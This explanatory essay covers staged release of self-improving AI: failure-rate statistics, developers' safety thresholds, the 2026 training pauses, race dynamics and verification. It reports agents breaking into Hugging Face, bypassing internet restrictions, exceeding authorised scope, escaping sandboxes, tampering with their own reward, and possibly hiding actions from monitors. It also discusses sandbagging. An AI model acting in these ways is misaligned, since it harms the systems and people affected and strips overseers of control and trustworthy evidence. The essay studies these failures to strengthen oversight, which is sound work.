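Test results usually form part of the evidence, and a run of successes proves less than people tend to expect. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time it runs. The chance that it gets through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

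(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, at least one failure would have appeared more than 95% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
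| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

After 3,000 runs without a failure, a developer still can't rule out a failure rate as high as 1,000 in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test doesn't show that.

The same calculation shows that releasing in small steps can expose a problem after fewer failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A test of 3,000 runs has about a 74% chance of finding no failures. If the developer then allows a million uses at once, it should expect about 100 failures. If it allows 30,000 uses and waits, it should expect about three, with a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In general, after n runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate implies at most about 3k expected failures in a next stage k times as large.

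This reasoning works only for failures that people notice and can repair. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, even three million runs without a failure leave too much risk for a million uses. The developer then needs another kind of evidence, for example that the system isn't connected to the equipment it would need to cause the harm.

The runs also have to be independent and representative. Repeating each of 30 tasks a hundred times gives 3,000 runs, but they may provide little more evidence than running each task once. And if every test lasts an hour, a clean record is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it works for a month.

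### Why modification weakens old evidence

Each use of an unchanged model adds evidence about how it behaves. Once the model changes, that evidence is useful only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

Suppose that the old version's failure rate is at most 0.1% and that the new version behaves differently in 2% of cases. If it fails in all of those, its failure rate could be as high as 2.1%, or 21 times the old bound. The developer can lower this bound by testing the cases where behaviour has changed. If 300 runs drawn from those cases produce no failures, the bound on the failure rate among them is 1%, which adds only 0.02 percentage points to the total. The new bound is then 0.12%, with about 90% confidence, since either of the two bounds could be wrong.

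That shortcut works only if the developer can reliably tell where behaviour has changed. For a small edit to a scaffold, the developer can compare both versions on the same tasks. But new weights can change behaviour slightly almost everywhere, and an agent's actions may differ between runs even if nobody has modified it.

If each change needed its own test of 3,000 runs, a system that makes 1,000 changes a day would need three million runs a day. The developer could instead test a day's changes together in one test, but would have to keep that version fixed during the test and, if it failed, find out which change was responsible. This is a reason to expand permission for self-modification more slowly than the other two kinds of permission, because self-modification keeps making the test evidence out of date.

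Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, the company checks whether further training has made a model materially more capable. If the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk, Google repeats the full assessment before releasing the new version externally. This rule is efficient, but because it depends on gains in capability, fine-tuning that weakened a model's safety habits without making it more capable would not trigger a new assessment.

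### The thresholds that companies have set

Staged release needs a rule for when to require stronger evidence. The three leading developers have each written thresholds for AI that improves AI. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

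| Developer and threshold | What meets it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, and published risk reports with outside review |
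| OpenAI, High | The effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
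| Google, acceleration | AI has been used to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than historical rates | A safety case before external or high-risk internal use, and stronger security |
| Google, automation | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The same kind of safety case, and stronger security still |

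Only OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a halt to development, but a self-improvement loop could make a lot of progress before the measure of speed confirmed that OpenAI had reached it. The framework's example is a generation of progress every four weeks, sustained for "several months". If that means four months, about four generations would arrive before the company could be sure. The other measure, a superhuman research agent, might give earlier warning, but it is harder to define.

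*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the framework for not defining the safeguards that would end a halt. It adds that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. Without a definition of the safeguards, the rule is strict on paper, because development can't resume until one exists. In practice, the company would have to write the definition while losing money from the halt, which is a poor time to set a demanding standard.

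Google's rule comes closest to restricting the loop itself. It treats using a model to automate AI research as a high-risk internal deployment, so a model past either threshold would need a safety case before Google used it for that. The rule doesn't require a safety case for further development, so Google could keep training the model without one.

Anthropic's commitment to delay models now depends on its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay a model past the threshold in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it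 has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched their safeguards.

Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply if a careless competitor is close behind, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promise does not cover. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against stopping alone, but it leaves the promise weakest in a close race, when developers have the most reason to hurry.

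Anthropic also clarified in July 2026 that it would not count progress as dramatically accelerated if the overall rate stayed constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This fits the threshold's purpose of detecting the start of a runaway. But people can lose control even at a constant pace, because the staff might understand less of each new model as AI gradually took over most of the research. The test of whether AI could replace all the researchers would not detect this until AI could replace them all.

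### Pachocki's rule for pace

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before training continues. This would cover the gap in Google's rule, because developers would have to justify creating a more capable model as well as using it.

The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that AI development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows, Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. He favoured combining stronger safeguards with coordinated slowdowns where developers need time to build that confidence. He also suggested that voluntary company policies might have to become mandatory standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved.

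The principle allows growth to continue, and developers can go faster if they learn to check models faster. Its weak point is the word "confidence", because people can become more confident after a long series of easy tests even if their control hasn't improved. A company that profits from speed also has a reason to be confident too soon. The principle would restrain a developer much more if someone else decided how much evidence was enough.

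Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the pace of development. Researchers can often detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He thinks this method is becoming less useful, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. OpenAI is exploring ways to combine the method with monitoring of the model's internal activity.

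### When tests don't resemble use

A system can pass every test and still fail in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier evaluations had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. The company built new tests from these failures before restoring limited access. This is evidence against relying on laboratory tests and for staged release, because a small amount of real use exposed the failures while few people had the model.

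Good behaviour can also fail to extend to new situations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pachocki, they kept to a limit on manipulating people but didn't apply the same restraint to other actions outside their task. A tester who had checked only for manipulation might have concluded that the agents respected limits in general.

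Real use is a weaker test of a system that can detect what its developer is testing for. OpenAI's framework defines "sandbagging" as behaviour in evaluations that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. A model might do badly on a test of research ability and so stay below a threshold. Another might behave well at every stage until it had enough access to pursue other goals. The 3/n rule gives no protection in such cases, because even a million clean runs under observation aren't representative of how the model behaves unobserved.

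Developers can reply that a system must have certain abilities before it can deceive them in this way. Google has a separate, lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and work out details of its own deployment. Evidence from models clearly below that threshold deserves more trust. Above it, developers need evidence that depends less on the model's cooperation, such as a test of whether a permission system stops a human attacker. Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI does much of the work behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether it has manipulated key evidence.

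### When capability jumps between stages

Small steps help only if developers can tell how large a step is. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines processing power with the efficiency of the methods. The purpose was to evaluate models well before they reached a dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using its techniques. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold, and had to rely on more subjective judgements than it would have liked.

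Capability can also rise without new training, as it did when the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench. A developer who had tested the model only with the simple scaffold would have badly underestimated what it could do. Google therefore tries to run its evaluations with suitable scaffolds and extra computing power. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below its main ones, to allow for growth before the next assessment.

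The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* expects self-improvement to come from many compounding gains rather than a single breakthrough. That would make sudden jumps less of a problem, but capability can still grow too much while a slow test is under way. Suppose collecting the evidence for a stage takes two months. Capability that doubles every eight months would rise by about 19% in that time, while capability that doubles every month would quadruple.

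Developers can deal with this by keeping the tested system fixed until they have the evidence, and by defining stages by capability instead of date. They can also try a new method at a small scale first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it ran smaller training runs while holding back its largest. A capability may still appear only at full scale, so the developer would also need to test the model during the large run and be prepared to stop it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, there is still no consensus on which signals should lead to a pause.

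### When control doesn't carry over

Suppose an agent makes 3,000 attempts to leave a sandbox and fails every time. The sandbox may have no flaw, or it may have one that this agent isn't capable of finding. The test results would be the same either way, but if there is a flaw, the next, more capable agent might find it and escape. This is the most serious objection to staged release, because it applies even if the tests are honest and the steps are small.

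A developer can test the controls against attackers more capable than the system they are meant to hold, such as skilled people with access to the sandbox's code and plenty of time. If these people also fail to break the sandbox, the developer has a better reason to use it for a somewhat stronger agent. This test becomes harder as systems approach and pass the abilities of the best human attackers, because the developer then has nothing stronger to test with.

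Another reply is to avoid raising capability and permissions at the same time. A more capable successor could start with the permissions of the earliest stage, even if its predecessor had earned many more. The developer would then see how well the old controls work with the new capability before it added autonomy or permission to modify anything. This would slow improvement, because the developer could not use its best model for its most important research straight away. It would also have to avoid assuming that trust earned by one model extends to the rest of the product line.

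These replies make it more likely that control will carry over from one stage to the next, but neither proves that it will. Omohundro's original plan avoided the problem by requiring a proof, while developers who rely on tests have to accept some uncertainty at every stage. How much they should accept depends on the consequences of a failure. Evidence from the previous stage may be good enough if a failure would be limited and reversible, but the case for moving to the next stage is much weaker if a failure could end people's ability to correct the system, because the third step of the original argument no longer holds.

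### Gates that stay closed

The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks developers should not be allowed to take some steps at all. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues for closing the "gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the top human level. He thinks people could not control a superintelligent system of this kind because they could neither understand nor predict it.

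He accepts stages below that line. His proposal would regulate AI in tiers, require extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops or deploys the most dangerous systems, and set hard limits on the computing power anyone may use to train or run AI. Developers could still build what he calls "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine all three properties. A system that only designs drugs could be superhuman at that task, and a general assistant could be useful while depending on a person's approval. Developers might one day cross the line, but only after people had developed the necessary science and institutions and humanity had deliberately decided to allow it.

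Aguirre and Pachocki both want safety to come before capability, but they disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Under Pachocki's principle, a developer may keep looking for the evidence by building somewhat more capable systems. Aguirre would stop before the dangerous combination, because he doubts that tests on weaker systems could ever justify it. His argument from unpredictability is not conclusive, since people can sometimes control a system without predicting each of its actions, as when they limit what a chess program is connected to. But he doesn't need to show that control is impossible. If the step is irreversible and nobody has shown that control would survive it, the argument for stages also supports stopping, at least for now.

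A firm limit is also easier to enforce than a judgement about confidence, provided that people can measure when a system reaches it. Aguirre's proposal uses computing power as the measure because few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could track the chips. But better software gets more capability from the same chips, so a fixed cap on computing power would allow more capable systems every year unless governments kept lowering it.

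## What happened when developers held capability back?

Staged release works only if developers wait when the evidence is missing. OpenAI and Anthropic held back training runs and finished models several times in 2026, which provides some evidence of whether companies will wait and what they lose by waiting. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI may have been the first leading laboratory to slow the release of one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

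| Measure | Trigger | What the company held back | For how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's freeze, April | Faulty training tasks piled up faster than people could check them | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month | A rebuilt system and a fresh check of every repaired task |
| OpenAI's training pause, August | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Astra looked unusually good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
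| Anthropic's training pause, August | Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | A new monitor, though some tasks were still on hold on 31 August |
| Limited rollout of GPT-6 Astra | Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems | The release, then the most advanced hacking abilities | About four weeks for the release, with no fixed end for the hacking abilities | Stronger safeguards allowed the release |
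| OpenAI's wider pause, September | An agent in training got round its internet restrictions | All training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days at most | Repairs after a security test |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks | The public release planned for October | No announced end | OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |
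| Anthropic's delay, November | No incident | Training of the next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training | Still in force in early December |

### What stopped and what continued

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which could restart. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products and the smaller training runs continued during the August pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the pause to affect later releases but not the next one, according to the Chinese business report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026).

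OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to extract forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, designed to tempt the models to attack the surrounding system instead of solving a hard task, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's delay may have contributed little to these results, because OpenAI credits the better behaviour to several long-running projects.

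The September pause was broader but shorter. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI also abandoned the model whose agent had bypassed the restrictions. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's figure of 11 days, ending on 1 October. That count starts with the incident on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to stop the rest to 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted only six days.

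OpenAI used the pause well by setting teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said it found no easy route that its monitors would have missed. But the agents found these flaws just weeks after the August repairs, which is a good reason not to treat the end of a pause as proof that the problem is solved.

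Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed customers' access more than it delayed research. The model had exceeded its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have since discussed keeping some future models in-house permanently. Anthropic said that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk. Such models could still help to build their successors.

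### The month when training outran checking

The case closest to the dilemma of fast changes and slow checks predates these incidents. Reinforcement learning uses training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automatic monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each one, and faults began to appear faster than the company could fix them.

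Anthropic froze all changes for roughly a month. It rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and scores that a model could get by cheating. In February, it had also discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after signs of cheating and restarted from a saved copy.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have, to find out what unchecked training might have produced. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. A month's delay seems minor compared with the risk of training a flagship model that way. But the freeze did not make the checking reliable, because reviewers sometimes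 dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use.

### What restraint cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave few figures. The most useful one is for monitoring, which requires extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. With a fixed number of processors, OpenAI could therefore produce about 17% less of that output.

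The direct cost of investigating the July attack was small. Experts told Fortune that the computing power probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, at most about 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue for the quarter to June, which 刘 puts at $6.7 billion.

Anthropic mostly lost staff time when it held capability back. During its security work in the spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. In November it postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller experiments continue, which will recover some of the lost time.

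Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public eleven days before he announced the delay, so it now also has to justify lost time to shareholders.

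### Did capability growth slow?

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no slowdown. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September 2024. But Astra already existed when OpenAI began its August pause, so its score mostly reflects work done before the pause.

The pauses were also too short to show up in the scores. When scores rise 15 points a year, a two-week delay lowers them by about 0.6 points and a six-week delay by about 1.7. The score for OpenAI's o1 differs by 0.4 points between two editions of Epoch AI's tables. Record scores also rise in jumps, often months apart, so a two-week delay is hard to detect.

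The index tracks the best public model from any company, so the top score can keep rising even if one developer stops. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The index also leaves out models that companies withhold, and employees told Axios that some unreleased systems surpass everything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research.

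If every leading developer lost six weeks a year, growth would fall from 15 points a year to about 13. Researchers would probably need several years of scores to distinguish that drop from ordinary variation. Dated private records of what each model could do would help them more than the public index, because they would show progress between releases.

### Why it is hard to hold back alone

Suppose that two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The points below are only an illustration:

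| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A gains one point by racing in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

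A penalty can change the result. If an inspector catches a racing company with probability p and takes away F points, racing costs the company p × F on average. Since racing gains one point, restraint pays when

p × F > 1.

With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 2 points. With a 10% chance, it has to exceed 10 points, which is more than twice what the winner of the race gets. Few governments could impose a penalty that large, so a rule against racing depends heavily on detection.

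Rivals can also punish each other without a government. Suppose the game repeats, each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, and a company that catches its rival racing in secret races from then on. The secret racer gains a point in every round before its rival notices and loses a point in every round after. A company does better by holding back only if its rival would notice secret racing within six rounds. If each round counts for only 70% as much as the one before, perhaps because an early lead decides the later rounds, the rival would have to notice within one round.

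Anthropic faced this problem when it removed its commitment to pause in February 2026. A company that promises to stop whatever its rivals do accepts 1 point while a careless rival gets 4. Anthropic now publishes safety goals instead, along with a risk report every three to six months. GovAI notes that Anthropic calls the goals "no hard commitments" and says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. Publishing these makes failures easier to detect, but the penalty is little more than embarrassment.

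OpenAI paused alone twice in two months, which the game would not predict. One explanation is that racing itself had become risky, because another attack like the one on Hugging Face could bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. If a company expects those losses to exceed one point in the game, it will hold back even without an inspector. A company also gives up much less by pausing for two weeks than by quitting the race, which is what "restrain" means in the game.

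Anthropic also held back after dropping its promise. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause its most capable models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of the month, it had disclosed its own pause of higher-risk training. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that each company halted only the parts of its work that it could not trust.

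Companies will evidently accept short delays to repair faults they know about. There is much less evidence that a company would stop for many months while its rivals carried on, to guard against a danger that has not yet appeared. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether companies choose to or have to. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found no assurance that either company would take enough time under market pressure.

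### Proposals to change the game

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This is the most direct restriction on self-modification that scientists from both groups have endorsed. It would let capability keep growing with people's consent, but it carried no penalty, and careless approval would satisfy its wording.

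In 2026, some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more coordination on the speed of development. Anthropic then called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry. Lawfulness matters because competition law often prevents rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force. Auditors might make detection more likely, but in the game's terms the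 penalty is still close to zero.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. He now wants Congress to require restraint. His proposals include risk assessments before each training run and before internal use, mandatory testing, and evaluators with the same access as employees. They would also let a regulator block the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

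Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research to make future models more capable, though the model may do safety research immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

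The wait costs less than its length suggests, because the previous model can carry on with the research. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days sets the company back by

W × (1 − 1/s) days.

| The new model speeds up research by | Setback from a 14-day wait | Setback from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
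| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The formula supports the comparison because, under it, the rule barely slows ordinary progress and slows the loop most when each model is far better at research than the last.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and asks readers to imagine that a runaway takes six more generations of Claude. Six such waits would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would give people time to learn a good deal about each model, but the rule does not require them to learn anything before a wait ends.

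Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits would address the danger more directly than a waiting period, but regulators would need a way to measure intelligence above human level.

### The case against slowing down

The US government's main argument is competition with China. In September, President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead. He also thinks fears about AI are overblown. But days earlier he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, so his government accepts some cooperation.

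Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept going. The risk of losing the lead is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a weak one against a pause of 11 days. The argument also holds only if the leader can control what it builds, because a country gains nothing from being first to build a dangerous system that escapes its developer's control.

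Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator. He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that the largest laboratories would write rules that only they could afford to follow. This worry applies more to audits and licences than to the waiting period, which would not affect a small company until it trained a model at the frontier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a law that would slow Google as well as itself, but anyone caught in the prisoner's dilemma should want such a law.

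Some critics think the companies are using restraint to excuse a race they should leave. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by competing with its rivals, Anthropic encourages them to adopt good practices but also to race. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. If he is right, a modest speed limit could do harm by making the race look safe enough to continue.

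### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, and testers can check whether the public version refuses certain requests, but a training loop is much harder to observe. An electricity supplier can tell that a data centre is busy, but not whether its processors are training a successor or answering customers. 刘 reports that some commentators suspected companies of using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and that outsiders could hardly tell whether safety was the real reason.

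| What a company might claim | What outsiders can check today | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| "We have withheld this model" | Whether customers can use it | Records of its use by staff and by other models |
| "We have stopped this training run" | Very little without access to the company | Complete records from every group of processors |
| "The new model did no capability research for 14 days" | Very little without access to the company | The date training ended, logs of all its work, and an agreed line between safety and capability research |
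| "A person approved every change" | Approval records, if the company shares them | Evidence that the person understood the changes |

Evaluators with inside access can learn much more, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An evaluator who relied on the company's logs before those repairs could have missed behaviour the logs were meant to record.

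In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI says it has asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Such a law would create records for an inspector to examine, but the inspector would also have to test whether the controls work. In the September incident, the training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.
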